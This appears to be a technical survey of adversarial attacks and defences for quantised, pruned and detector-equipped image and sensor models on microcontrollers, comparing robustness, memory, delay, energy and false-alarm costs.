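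Costa and Pinto tested three image models small enough for a microcontroller: a CIFAR-10 classifier, a person detector and a model that recognises coffee plant diseases. They quantised each one to 16 and 8 bits for TensorFlow Lite Micro, widely used software for running models on microcontrollers, and ran ten attacks. Quantisation alone hardly affected accuracy on unattacked images. At 8 bits, the CIFAR-10 model lost 0.8 percentage points and the others lost 0.3 or less. But 88% of the CIFAR-10 model's estimated gradients were zero at 8 bits, up from 70% at 32 bits.

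ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from a model's scores, reduced the 32-bit CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 24.7%. It found no usable gradient in the 8-bit model and left the pictures unchanged, so accuracy stayed at 87.5%. But the pictures ZOO had altered for the 32-bit model reduced the 8-bit model's accuracy to 39.6%. One version of the Square Attack, which tries random square patches, showed the same pattern. The 8-bit model's accuracy was 82.3% when the attack ran on it directly and 29.9% when Costa and Pinto transferred the examples from the 32-bit model. A developer who ran only the direct attacks would have overestimated the 8-bit model's robustness.

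Whether an adversarial example still fools the model after the move to 8 bits depends largely on how much the attack changed the picture. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. Its changes to CIFAR-10 pictures were typically about 0.4 brightness levels, based on the distortion that Costa and Pinto report, and the 8-bit model still classified 78.4% of the pictures correctly. A version of the Carlini–Wagner attack made changes of about 1.2 levels, and the 8-bit model classified only 5.6% correctly.

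Costa and Pinto nevertheless conclude that 8-bit models are generally more robust, partly because some black-box attacks needed larger changes to fool them. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack made changes about seven times as large at 8 bits as at 32. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful attack proves only that a change of a given size is enough. The attack may have missed a smaller one, which is harder to find when the model's output changes in steps, as it does at 8 bits.

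### Adversarially trained models at 8 bits

Costa and Pinto also adversarially trained the three models at 32 bits, using PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 2/255), and then quantised them. For the two attacks in the table, they created the adversarial pictures on the 32-bit version of each model and transferred them to the quantised versions. Each cell gives accuracy without and then with adversarial training.

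| Model | Bits | Unaltered pictures | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 88.3% → 82.2% | 7.1% → 69.3% | 0.0% → 2.0% |
| | 16 | 88.2% → 82.2% | 8.0% → 70.7% | 0.3% → 3.5% |
| | 8 | 87.5% → 81.8% | 9.8% → 73.2% | 5.6% → 18.0% |
| Person detector | 32 | 91.3% → 78.7% | 1.3% → 78.9% | 0.0% → 25.4% |
| | 16 | 91.0% → 78.5% | 1.8% → 81.0% | 1.7% → 36.4% |
| | 8 | 91.0% → 78.5% | 2.2% → 81.4% | 3.3% → 42.6% |
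| Coffee plants | 32 | 97.0% → 95.9% | 6.0% → 70.1% | 0.0% → 12.5% |
| | 16 | 97.0% → 95.8% | 6.0% → 70.5% | 0.8% → 14.0% |
| | 8 | 97.0% → 96.0% | 9.5% → 76.9% | 3.3% → 29.5% |

Quantisation did not undo the training. It reduced the trained models' accuracy on unaltered pictures by at most 0.4 points. From 32 to 8 bits, accuracy rose by 3 to 7 points under AutoAttack and by 16 to 17 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack, perhaps because some perturbations got lost in the transfer. The training itself did more harm to ordinary accuracy, especially in the person detector, which lost about 12 points. (That model's accuracy under AutoAttack is higher than on unaltered pictures, probably because the attack used only some of the test pictures.)

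The AutoAttack results make the models look more robust than they are, because the attack could change each input value by at most 0.004 for the first two models and 0.009 for the coffee model. The usual limit is 8/255, or about 0.031. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed individual values by up to about 0.02, more than the models had been trained to withstand, and the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model then classified only 18% of images correctly. It would probably also do badly against AutoAttack at 8/255.

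A comparison with defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the softened outputs of a first, also suggests caution about the AutoAttack scores. Distillation left the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model with 65.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost as much as adversarial training did. But the Carlini–Wagner attack cut the distilled model's accuracy to 5% with changes no larger than it needed against an undefended model. The size of the change an attacker needs is better evidence for adversarial training. The training forced DeepFool to make changes about 5 times as large on CIFAR-10, 13 times as large on the person detector and twice as large on the coffee model.

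Costa and Pinto count a defence as working if an attack reduces accuracy by less than 20 points, and they conclude that every defence that worked at 32 bits also worked at 8. Accuracy under attack still fell at lower precision in some cases. Under a direct Square Attack, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model scored 63.5% at 32 bits, 44.5% at 16 and 54.0% at 8. None of the four training-based defences they tried reliably stopped transferred examples, not even ensemble adversarial training, which was designed to stop them.

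They measured accuracy and perturbation size, but not speed on the chip. They infer from the unchanged network that adversarial training adds no delay.

The other two of Costa and Pinto's six defences clean the input before it reaches the model. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the picture, and Pixel Defend reconstructs the picture with a second network. With squeezing, the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model had 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the person detector 95.3%, but the coffee model only 14.4%. Costa and Pinto tested these defences only on examples made against undefended models, so the results do not show how well the defences work against an attacker who allows for the cleaning. They consider squeezing feasible on microcontrollers with hardware for signal processing or floating-point arithmetic. Pixel Defend's network has more than two million weights, too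 many to fit on the nRF54L15 even at 8 bits each.

### Attacking through a 32-bit substitute

An attacker can avoid the staircase by building a smooth copy of the model. Huckelberry and colleagues' copying attack, described in the first section, used a 32-bit substitute, which gave PGD ordinary gradients to follow. The attack lowered the 8-bit original's CIFAR-10 accuracy by 47.3 points, compared with 19.7 points for the best earlier attack with access to the model's scores.

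The attacker queries the device by connecting a second microcontroller that imitates the camera and reads the predicted class from the output pins. The attacker knows nothing about the model's internals except that the model uses 8 bits.

Huckelberry and colleagues estimated how long the attacks would take by multiplying the number of queries by the average time per query, which they measured on three boards. The 50,000 queries would take 0.5 hours on the fastest board, 1.8 on the next and 3.4 on the slowest. The Square Attack variant with the 19.7-point drop would take 18.5 to 135.6 hours, which corresponds to about 2,000 queries for each of 1,000 pictures. The Square Attack would therefore be quicker for fewer than 25 pictures, provided that the device reveals its scores.

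Huckelberry and colleagues also ran the substitute attack on the 32-bit version of the model. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 40.2%, a drop of 44.6 points, compared with 47.3 at 8 bits. Quantisation therefore gave this model no protection against an attacker who could copy it. The attack worked about equally well on both versions, although the paper calls the weakness specific to quantised hardware. Only the older score-based attacks differed, and they were much less effective at 8 bits.

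The size of the advantage over those attacks is uncertain because Huckelberry and colleagues took the other attacks' figures from Costa and Pinto instead of rerunning them, and the perturbation limits differed. Their method was less effective on the person detector, where it reduced accuracy by 10 to 13 points. The Square Attack, which needs the model's output scores, reduced it by 26.4. They suggest that a model with only two classes has a simpler decision boundary that is harder to cross.

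Huckelberry and colleagues did not attack any adversarially trained models. Costa and Pinto tested such models at 8 bits, but with small perturbations and no substitute of this kind. Neither study shows how an adversarially trained 8-bit model would fare against a substitute attack at 8/255. Developers could test this on their own product, since they already have the training pictures and the queries take at most a few hours. They could also skip the copying and run PGD directly on the 32-bit original, which should produce a stronger attack than an imperfect copy does.

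### Conflicting results on gradients

Costa and Pinto attribute poor transfer partly to a change in the gradient's direction. They converted the quantised models back to 32 bits and measured the cosine similarity between their gradients and those of the original models, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The similarity was 0.99 for the coffee models but 0.00 for the CIFAR-10 models and the person detectors.

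Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, found almost no difference between the 32-bit and 8-bit versions of two small networks that read brain signals and recognise which of four movements a person is imagining. They obtained the 8-bit gradients by simulating the rounding on a server in a form that standard attacks can differentiate. The similarity to the 32-bit gradients was 0.998 for one network and 0.996 for the other. The first network's accuracy under PGD was 22.8% at 32 bits and 22.6% at 8 bits, and adversarial examples made for one version were at least 99% as effective on the other as a direct attack.

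The tasks and quantisation methods differ, so both findings could be correct. But Costa and Pinto's similarity of 0.00 is hard to reconcile with some of their other results. They report 0.00 even at 16 bits, where rounding barely changes the weights, and their AutoAttack examples transferred almost perfectly to the same models. A developer shouldn't count on quantisation to misdirect an attacker.

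Rehman and Shafique checked their simulation on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a GPU. The model on the device gave the same answer as the simulated one for 95 to 98% of the signals, with or without an attack. Testing a simulated 8-bit model on a server may therefore be a good first check, although the Jetson was much larger than a microcontroller and ran some layers at 32 bits.

Quantisation did not always save time on that device either. One network ran 26% faster and drew 21% less power, but the other took about twice as long as it did at 32 bits, apparently because the software kept converting numbers between the two formats. Rehman and Shafique did not test adversarially trained models.

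### Fewer than 8 bits

Some developers store weights with only two to four bits to save more memory. Song and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, found that adversarially trained models lost accuracy faster than ordinary ones as the number of bits decreased, including on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits. According to Costa and Pinto, the same work found that adversarially trained models were also easier to fool below 5 bits than at 32 bits.

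*A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) reports that choosing quantisation settings carefully can recover much of the lost robustness. The developer has to search for these settings on the server, but the device does no extra work.

It also matters when robust training takes place. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* that results in this field conflict because some studies train for robustness before quantisation, some during it and some not at all. Training during quantisation simulates the rounding so that the weights can adapt to it, and treats each rounding step as if it had an ordinary gradient. Costa and Pinto could not retrain their finished 8-bit models this way because the TensorFlow Lite Micro format does not allow exact gradients, so they trained at 32 bits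 and quantised afterwards.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, which saves memory or time only if the software can skip the zeros. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or filters, so the remaining network is smaller and runs faster on ordinary hardware. After either kind, developers usually fine-tune the network, training it a little more to recover accuracy.

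Studies disagree about how pruning affects robustness. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites one in which heavy unstructured pruning reduced robustness considerably, and another in which structured pruning made ordinary models almost as robust as adversarially trained ones. It attributes the disagreement to differences in what the researchers pruned, when they pruned it and how they trained the network.

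In the brain-signal experiments, Rehman and Shafique removed half of the individual weights and fine-tuned the networks. Neither ordinary accuracy nor accuracy under PGD changed by more than a percentage point. When they removed 70% of the weights from one network, it scored 26.0% without an attack and 24.0% with one. Guessing among the four classes gives 25%, so the small gap between those scores doesn't show that the network is robust.

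Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, explain why structured compression can be risky. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$. The layer is easy to compress if a few directions in the matrix account for most of its effect, because the developer can then discard the rest. But an attacker can aim the perturbation at exactly those directions. In the simplest case, where $k$ equally strong directions carry the whole effect of a layer of width $h$, their bound is

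$$\lVert W \rVert_2 \le \frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\,\lVert W \rVert_F .$$

The left side is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a perturbation, and $\lVert W \rVert_F$ is the overall size of the weights. The bound rises as $k$ falls. For example, if a layer of width 2 has an overall size of 3 spread evenly over two directions, it magnifies any perturbation by about 2.1. If all of that size is in one direction, a perturbation in that direction grows by a factor of 3, or 41% more. Over eight such layers the difference would reach a factor of 16, although the strongest directions of successive layers rarely line up so closely.

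The weakness comes from the concentration of the weights, so it can be present before the developer removes anything. Barsbey and colleagues found that it persisted under adversarial training. When they pruned an adversarially trained model and fine-tuned it, robustness fell faster than ordinary accuracy, even when the fine-tuning used adversarial examples. A developer who checks only ordinary accuracy while pruning can lose much of the robustness without noticing.

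For a microcontroller, 8-bit quantisation is the safer way to save memory after adversarial training. If the model is still too large, there is better evidence for robust distillation into a smaller network, as in the radio-signal study, than for heavy pruning. Developers can also use adversarial fine-tuning after compression, but it requires the same attack steps as the original training, and they have to test the final 8-bit file again.

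### When the small model exposes the large one

Putting a compressed model on devices can also make the developer's larger model on the server more vulnerable to attack. Many products run a small model on the device and a larger one from the same developer on a server. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied 19 such pairs of image classifiers. They assumed that the attacker had fully extracted the device's model but could only query the server's.

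An attacker who used the small model as a guide needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries to fool the large model on the server. In some pairs, adversarial examples made on the small model were as effective against the server's model as examples made on that model itself. The attack was easier when the two models were more alike, and compression methods that take little compute, such as quantisation, tend to produce close copies.

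To defend the small model, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned it to behave less like the large one. Adversarial examples then transferred 50 to 80% less often, and attackers needed 2 to 10 times as many queries. The extra training runs on the server and doesn't enlarge the small model, but some of the added risk remains.

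## What does a detector add to the cost of each prediction?

Unlike adversarial training, a detector adds computation to every prediction, including the many where nobody has tampered with the input. A camera that classifies one picture a second runs the detector 86,400 times a day.

For each input $x$, the detector calculates a score $s(x)$ and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Developers can set the threshold without attack data by choosing a tolerable false-alarm rate $f$, scoring a large set of clean inputs, and picking $\tau$ so that only a fraction $f$ of the scores exceed it. Xu and Li sort detectors by the evidence used to calculate the score, which largely determines what the device must compute and store.

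### Simplified copies of the input

In Costa and Pinto's experiments, feature squeezing cleaned pictures before classification. Xu, Evans and Qi, who introduced the method in *Feature Squeezing* (2017), also used it to detect attacks. A frog still looks like a frog after slight blurring, whereas blurring often destroys a finely tuned perturbation. With two simplified copies, the detector works like this:

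1. Classify the original picture $x$ and keep the class probabilities $p(x)$.
2. Reduce the number of colour levels and classify the result, $x_1$.
3. Smooth the original and classify the result, $x_2$.
4. Add up the absolute differences between each copy's probabilities and the original's, and take the larger total:

$$s(x) = \max_{j=1,2} \lVert p(x) - p(x_j) \rVert_1 .$$

Suppose the original gets 90% for "frog" and 10% for "truck", and the smoothed copy gets 30% and 70%. The score is then at least 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, out of a maximum of 2.

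With two copies of the input, the network runs three times instead of once, so delay and energy use roughly triple. Memory use hardly grows, because the runs happen one after another and reuse the same buffers.

*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports detection accuracy of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the method detected several kinds of attack on images, provided the attacker did not know about it. The method also has to suit the data. Xu and Li point out that smoothing can erase the short spikes that matter in industrial signals, and that reducing the precision of a protocol field makes no sense.

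### Statistics of internal features

An adversarial example may get a confident answer and still produce unusual values inside the network. Mahalanobis scoring looks for these in a late layer, whose output is a list of $d$ numbers, $h(x)$. Before deployment, the developer calculates the average list $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ that records how the numbers vary together. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

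$$s(x) = \min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

The matrix gives a deviation in a feature more weight if that feature normally varies little. The network runs only once, but the device has to store $Cd + d^2$ numbers for $C$ classes and $d$ features. With ten classes and 64 features, these numbers take up 19 KB at 32 bits each. With 512 features, they take up 1.1 MB, which is most of the nRF54L15's permanent storage.

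A related method, local intrinsic dimensionality, compares the input with its nearest neighbours among stored clean examples. Ten thousand examples with 512 one-byte features each take 5 MB, and the device must search them for every prediction. Xu and Li think the method suits gateways better than tiny devices, and warn that the stored examples can leak private data.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, designed a more compact check for microcontrollers. At two layers, a small add-on predicts the layer's output from the output of the layer before it. For each of the $d_\ell$ values $a_{\ell,i}$ in layer $\ell$, the add-on supplies an expected value $\mu_{\ell,i}$ and a normal spread $\sigma_{\ell,i}$. The score is the average squared surprise, weighted over the layers:

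$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{w_\ell}{d_\ell} \sum_{i=1}^{d_\ell} \left(\frac{a_{\ell,i}-\mu_{\ell,i}}{\sigma_{\ell,i}}\right)^2 .$$

Lamaakal and colleagues estimate the extra storage at a few tens of kilobytes, but this holds only towards the smaller settings they mention. Their formula for the number of weights gives 8 KB per layer at the smallest settings and 132 KB at the largest, so two layers could need from 17 to 264 KB.

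### Uncertainty of the output

The detector that adds the least computation uses the class probabilities the model already produces, with the score $s(x) = 1 - \max_c p_c(x)$. It needs one comparison per prediction. But neural networks often assign high probability to wrong answers, and an attacker can aim for such an answer.

Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks gives a better estimate of uncertainty than using one. But three networks need three runs for each prediction and three sets of weights, which is too much for many microcontrollers. *QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) instead uses one network with several small output blocks. During training, each block learns from a temporary exit at a different depth, so that the blocks don't all make the same mistakes. The developer removes these exits after training. The blocks add about 8,200 weights, compared with 397,000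 in an older design that keeps its early exits.

To monitor a device, Ghanathe and Wilton average the model's confidence over its last 100 predictions and raise an alarm if the average is too low. This can reveal a fogged lens, but a single attacked picture has almost no effect on the average. If the model's confidence on that picture is 0.4 instead of 0.9, the average falls by 0.005.

### Reconstruction and context

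An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input to a few numbers and rebuilds it. After training on clean data only, it should rebuild normal inputs well and unusual ones badly. If $g(x)$ is the rebuilt version of an input with $d$ values, the score is the average squared error:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert x - g(x) \rVert_2^2 .$$

Xu and Li assign these detectors to gateways and the cloud because rebuilding an input can take a lot of computation. That is reasonable for large pictures but seems too cautious for small inputs. For example, an autoencoder for 128 vibration values, with layers of 32, 8, 32 and 128 values, has about 8,900 parameters, which fit into 9 KB at 8 bits each. The nRF54L15 would run it in less than a tenth of a millisecond at one multiplication per clock cycle.

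Context detectors check whether an input fits its surroundings. Suppose four temperature sensors hang in one pump room and normally differ by about two degrees. For each reading $x$, the detector takes the median $m$ of the other three and divides the difference by the usual spread $\sigma$:

$$s(x) = \frac{|x - m|}{\sigma}.$$

If one sensor reports 71 degrees and the others 52, 54 and 55, the score is 17/2 = 8.5, far above a threshold of, say, 4. For network traffic, a rule can simply check that the packet count, total bytes and mean packet size agree. The arithmetic is trivial, but the detector needs trustworthy data from other devices, and somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026) likewise associates runtime monitoring with higher overhead and stronger protection than simple detectors.

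The next table compares the methods for a model with ten classes. The 2% figure comes from Lamaakal and colleagues, and the other sizes follow from the formulas and examples above.

| Evidence | Runs of the main network | Stored reference data | Other work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simplified copies | 3 | a threshold | colour reduction, smoothing |
| Distance to class averages, 64 features | 1 | 19 KB | about 5,000 multiplications |
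| Layer-to-layer surprise, two layers | 1 | 17–264 KB | typically under 2% more computation |
| Confidence of one network | 1 | a threshold | one comparison |
| Ensemble of three networks | 3 | two more networks | averaging |
| Reconstruction, 128 values | 1 | 9 KB | one run of a small second network |
| Neighbouring sensors | 1 | usual differences | readings from other devices |

### Measurements on microcontrollers

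Such counts are only a rough guide to delay and energy, and Xu and Li found that studies rarely report either for specific hardware. *Intelligent defense at the edge* (Kumar and Jerlin, 2026) reviews 114 studies of IoT intrusion detection. The test machines it lists as typical are Jetson Nano and Raspberry Pi boards and workstations with GPUs, all far larger than a microcontroller.

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) measured delay on two microcontrollers, the STM32F303RC and the STM32L562RE. Its detector uses the chip's power consumption, which varies with the numbers the network processes, so it works even if the model's owner keeps the model secret. However, somebody has to modify the circuit to add a small resistor to the supply line.

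Before deployment, the developer records the power consumption for about 100 ordinary inputs of each class while the network's last layer runs. After filtering out noise, the developer picks one recording per class as a template and calculates how strongly the others correlate with it. These correlations have a mean $\bar r$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_r$. For each new input, the detector makes one recording and calculates its correlation $r$ with the template for the predicted class. The score is the distance from the mean:

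$$t = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

The detector raises an alarm if an ordinary input would produce a value this extreme less than once in 100,000 times, which corresponds to a distance of about 4.7 standard deviations. In 318,400 tests with ordinary and adversarial inputs, it missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms.

The prediction took 0.96 milliseconds alone and 2.6 milliseconds with the detector on the same chip. If the chip draws the same power throughout, the energy per prediction also rises about 2.7-fold. But the detector's analysis takes about 1.65 milliseconds however long the network runs, so it would add less than 2% to the prediction time of a network that needs 95 milliseconds. One recording takes up 10 KB, so templates of the same length for ten classes need another 100 KB of storage.

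The on-chip version may be inaccurate. The noise filter keeps a signal at 26.25 MHz, but the chips' own converters take only about 5 million samples a second, too few to capture that signal directly. The signal could still appear at a lower frequency, but a developer should test the accuracy with the converter that the product will use.

The other two microcontroller studies compared their detectors mainly with ensembles. On an STM32F767ZI with 512 KB of working memory, Ghanathe and Wilton measured delays 31% shorter with their detector than with an early-exit ensemble, and 47% shorter than with an ensemble of separate networks. Neither ensemble for CIFAR-10 fitted on an STM32L432KC, which has 64 KB of working memory and 256 KB of storage. The early-exit ensemble was 270 KB too large, and the separate networks were 1.9 KB too large.

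Lamaakal and colleagues also measured energy. Their table compares a model that has their detector with a baseline that calculates a simple uncertainty measure:

| Chip and task | Version | Storage | Working memory | Delay | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chip, CIFAR-10 | baseline | 280 KB | 128 KB | 95 ms | 3.7 mJ |
| | with detector | 292 KB | 120 KB | 83 ms | 3.3 mJ |
| Smaller chip, CIFAR-10 | baseline | 180 KB | 92 KB | 260 ms | 9.5 mJ |
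| | with detector | 158 KB | 85 KB | 178 ms | 6.4 mJ |
| Smaller chip, spoken commands | baseline | 140 KB | 60 KB | 170 ms | 6.0 mJ |
| | with detector | 118 KB | 51 KB | 113 ms | 4.7 mJ |

A detector adds work, so it can't by itself make a network faster. The table shows that the complete package runs on small chips, but subtracting the rows doesn't show what the detector alone uses, because the version with the detector also merges some of the network's operations and the baseline computes some statistics of its own. Feature squeezing would need three runs of the CIFAR-10 baseline, which would take about 780 milliseconds and 28.5 millijoules on the smaller chip.

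Both studies tested their monitors on noise, blur, fog and unfamiliar data, but not on adversarial examples. Their results show that devices have the resources to run a monitor, but not whether it would detect an attack.

### Adversarial patches in front of a camera

A printed patch often causes unusually strong activity in the network at the spot where it appears in the picture. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *EdgeShield*, look for this activity with only the first two layers of VGG-16, an older image classifier. At each position $(h,w)$ they average the layer's $C$ output channels $F_i$, and the score is the highest average in the picture:

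$$s(x) = \max_{h,w} \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} F_i(h,w).$$

The detector's threshold let 95% of clean pictures pass. The patches covered 6% of each picture and reduced VGG-16's accuracy from 70.3% to 0.8%. Against patches made for five different networks, the detector reached F-scores of 97.4 to 97.6%. The F-score accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. With equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures and 5% false alarms, the highest possible F-score is about 97.6%, so the detector must have caught nearly every patch.

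Zhong and colleagues compare the detector's running time with that of the full VGG-16 network. On a desktop Intel i9 processor, the detector's two layers took 9.5 milliseconds and the full network took 58.6. But a small camera would more likely run a compact classifier such as MobileNet-V2, which took 11.5 milliseconds on the same processor. Adding the detector to MobileNet-V2 would increase the delay by 82% and the energy use by 97%.

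The detector also needs too much memory and computation for most microcontrollers, although the two layers have fewer than 40,000 weights. For a 224 by 224 pixel picture, the second layer produces 3.2 million values. Software could save memory by processing the picture in strips and keeping only the highest average, but the 1.9 billion multiplications would remain. At one per clock cycle, the nRF54L15 would need 15 seconds per picture. An edge device with a GPU is a more realistic choice for this detector, though the published timings come from a graphics card, a desktop processor and an Apple M2, not IoT boards.

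### Detectors inside the accelerator

In 2020 two research designs moved detection into accelerators, the chips that speed up neural networks. DNNGuard ran a detection network beside the main one on a shared accelerator, so the two did not have to take turns. Ptolemy traced the path of neurons that contributed most to an answer and compared it with paths stored for clean inputs of the same class. Both required changes to the chip, which a company that buys standard parts cannot make.

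The later EMShepherd monitors an accelerator on a reprogrammable chip from outside, by classifying the chip's electromagnetic emissions while the network runs. It takes 169 milliseconds per check in Paul and Zuzak's comparison. On microcontrollers with a built-in accelerator, such as the STM32N647A0, the extra runs for squeezing or reconstruction should be faster even without a special detection circuit, as long as any second network fits into memory.

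### 864 false alarms a day

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a camera that checks one picture a second would raise 864 false alarms a day. If a person needs 30 seconds to look at each, that takes more than seven hours. At the 5% rate that Zhong and colleagues chose, there would be 4,320 false alarms a day.

Most alarms are false when attacks are rare. Let $p$ be the share of attacked inputs and $q$ the share of attacks that the detector catches. The share of alarms that are real is

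$$\frac{p\,q}{p\,q + (1-p)f}.$$

If someone attacks ten of the day's pictures and the detector catches nine, about 1% of the alarms are real, so staff will soon stop checking them.

At one picture a second, the camera needs a false-alarm rate of about 1.7 in a million to average one false alarm a week. If a detector raises no alarm on $N$ independent clean inputs, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/N$ (with 95% confidence), so the developer needs about 1.8 million clean pictures, with no false alarms, to show that the rate is low enough. Paul and Zuzak's results imply that they tested roughly 60,000 to 76,000 ordinary inputs. Even with no false alarms in that many tests, the camera could still raise about four a day.

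A developer can also require several alarms in a row. If errors were independent, three consecutive false alarms at a 1% rate would occur about once every twelve days. In practice, the same glare or shadow affects many successive pictures, so the improvement will be smaller. The system also can no longer catch an attack that lasts for only one picture.

A device that makes few predictions raises few false alarms, but a large fleet of such devices can still raise many. Ten thousand water meters that each make one prediction a day produce 100 false alarms daily at a 1% false alarm rate. Handling those alarms at five minutes each takes one full-time employee.

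### Why one threshold does not fit all devices

A detector's threshold has to be set for each model and the hardware it runs on. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the threshold that let 95% of clean pictures pass was 1.55 for the first layer of VGG-16, 4.48 for the second, and 11.08 for the first layer of another network. Paul and Zuzak's method requires new templates whenever the chip or the model changes. An operator who retrains a model every month therefore also has to check the detector's threshold every month.

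Even small differences between devices can change the false-alarm rate considerably. Suppose the scores of clean inputs follow a normal distribution and the threshold gives exactly 1% false alarms on the test device. If a second device has a slightly different sensor that raises all scores by one standard deviation, its false-alarm rate is 9.2%, or about 8,000 false alarms a day for the camera. If the sensor lowers the scores by the same amount, false alarms almost vanish, but attacks get through more easily.

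Sensor wear and changes in the weather shift the scores in the same way as an attack. Ghanathe and Wilton found that fog lowered their network's average confidence by 25% and random noise by 20%. They wanted these drops because they were looking for conditions in which the model becomes unreliable. However, a system that treats every drop in confidence as an attack would raise false alarms in fog.

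The owner can't tell from a score why an input is unusual, but can reduce the confusion by collecting clean data for each device type and season and by recalibrating regularly. Automatic recalibration saves labour, but an attacker who changes the inputs slowly enough can use it to shift what the detector treats as normal. Xu and Li therefore advise against adding suspicious inputs to the long-term baseline before anyone has confirmed what they are.

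### What a device can do after an alarm

Many IoT devices have no operator, so the developer has to decide in advance what the device does after an alarm. Taking a second reading is often the response that uses the fewest resources. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it raises the average number of predictions by about 1%. It helps if a reflection or a badly placed patch caused the alarm, but not if the attacker controls the input permanently.

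If the second reading also looks suspicious, a door lock can refuse to open and ask for a code, and a heating controller can keep its last setting for a few minutes. For industrial control, Xu and Li recommend taking a redundant measurement or switching to a safe operating mode before shutting the system down. If every alarm stops the production line, an attacker can halt production with a sticker that triggers the detector.

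Paul and Zuzak describe two modes. The first withholds each prediction until the detector has approved it, and the second releases the prediction at once and raises any alarm later. For a camera that must stop a robot arm within a few dozen milliseconds, the first mode is feasible if the analysis runs on the same chip as the model. If a second chip does the analysis, feasibility depends on the connection between the chips. They calculate a total of 12.6 milliseconds over a fast link and 871 milliseconds over a slow one. In the second mode, the arm may already have moved when the alarm arrives.

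### On the device, at the gateway or in the cloud

A detector on the device reacts quickly, works without a connection and keeps the data private, but an attacker who takes over the device can switch it off. A gateway can run larger models, compare neighbouring sensors and check the network traffic that already passes through it. The cloud can compare thousands of devices and spot slow trends, but Kumar and Jerlin note that sending everything to a central detector causes heavy traffic, delay and privacy problems.

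For a battery-powered sensor, the deciding factor is often how much energy the radio uses. Sending a colour picture of 96 by 96 pixels at 250 kilobits per second takes 0.9 seconds and uses about 11 millijoules on the nRF54L15. One picture every second would empty a typical coin cell in less than three days.

In a cascade, a cheap detector on the device checks every input and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger detector at the gateway. If the two checks use $E_1$ and $E_2$ of the device's energy, including transmission, and the device forwards the share $r$ of its inputs, the average is

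$$E = E_1 + r\,E_2 .$$

With $r$ = 1%, the camera sends 864 pictures a day, and the coin cell could power the radio for almost nine months, not counting the energy needed to take and classify the pictures.

A cascade also reduces false alarms. Suppose the first detector catches 90% of attacks with 1% false alarms, and the second catches 95% of the attacks it receives but wrongly flags 5% of the clean inputs it receives as attacks. If their errors are independent, false alarms fall from 864 to 43 a day, and the cascade catches 85.5% of attacks. It can't catch more than 90%, because the gateway doesn't receive the attacks that the first detector misses. The errors are more likely to be independent if the two detectors use different evidence, such as the model's confidence on the device and neighbouring sensors at the gateway.

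The savings depend on $r$ staying small. In fog, or when an attacker triggers the first detector, the device may forward nearly every picture and drain its battery. The developer should therefore limit how many inputs a device may forward per hour, and decide what the device does with suspicious inputs after it reaches that limit.

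## Do detectors work against attackers who know about them?

A detector can catch nearly every example of a known attack and still fail against an attacker who takes the detector into account. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a detector that recognised 98.5% of their standard attacks on handwritten digits. When they aimed the same attack at the model and detector together, it succeeded every time.

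### An attack with two goals

An ordinary attack only has to cause a wrong answer. An adaptive attack also has to keep the detector's score $s$ from exceeding its threshold $\tau$:

$$f_\theta(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad s(x+\delta) \le \tau, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

PGD can pursue both goals at once if the attacker gives it a combined quantity to maximise:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \;-\; \lambda \,\max\big(0,\; s(x+\delta)-\tau\big).$$

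The first term grows as the model's answer gets worse. The second is zero while the score is below the threshold and adds a penalty weighted by $\lambda$ above it. Against feature squeezing, for example, the attacker looks for a perturbation that makes the network classify a frog image, its colour-reduced copy and its smoothed copy all as "truck", so that the three results agree and the score stays low.

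Colour reduction rounds the input's colour values, which masks the gradient. An attacker can get around this by applying the rounding in the forward pass and skipping it in the backward pass. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes this technique as often effective against defences that clean the input.

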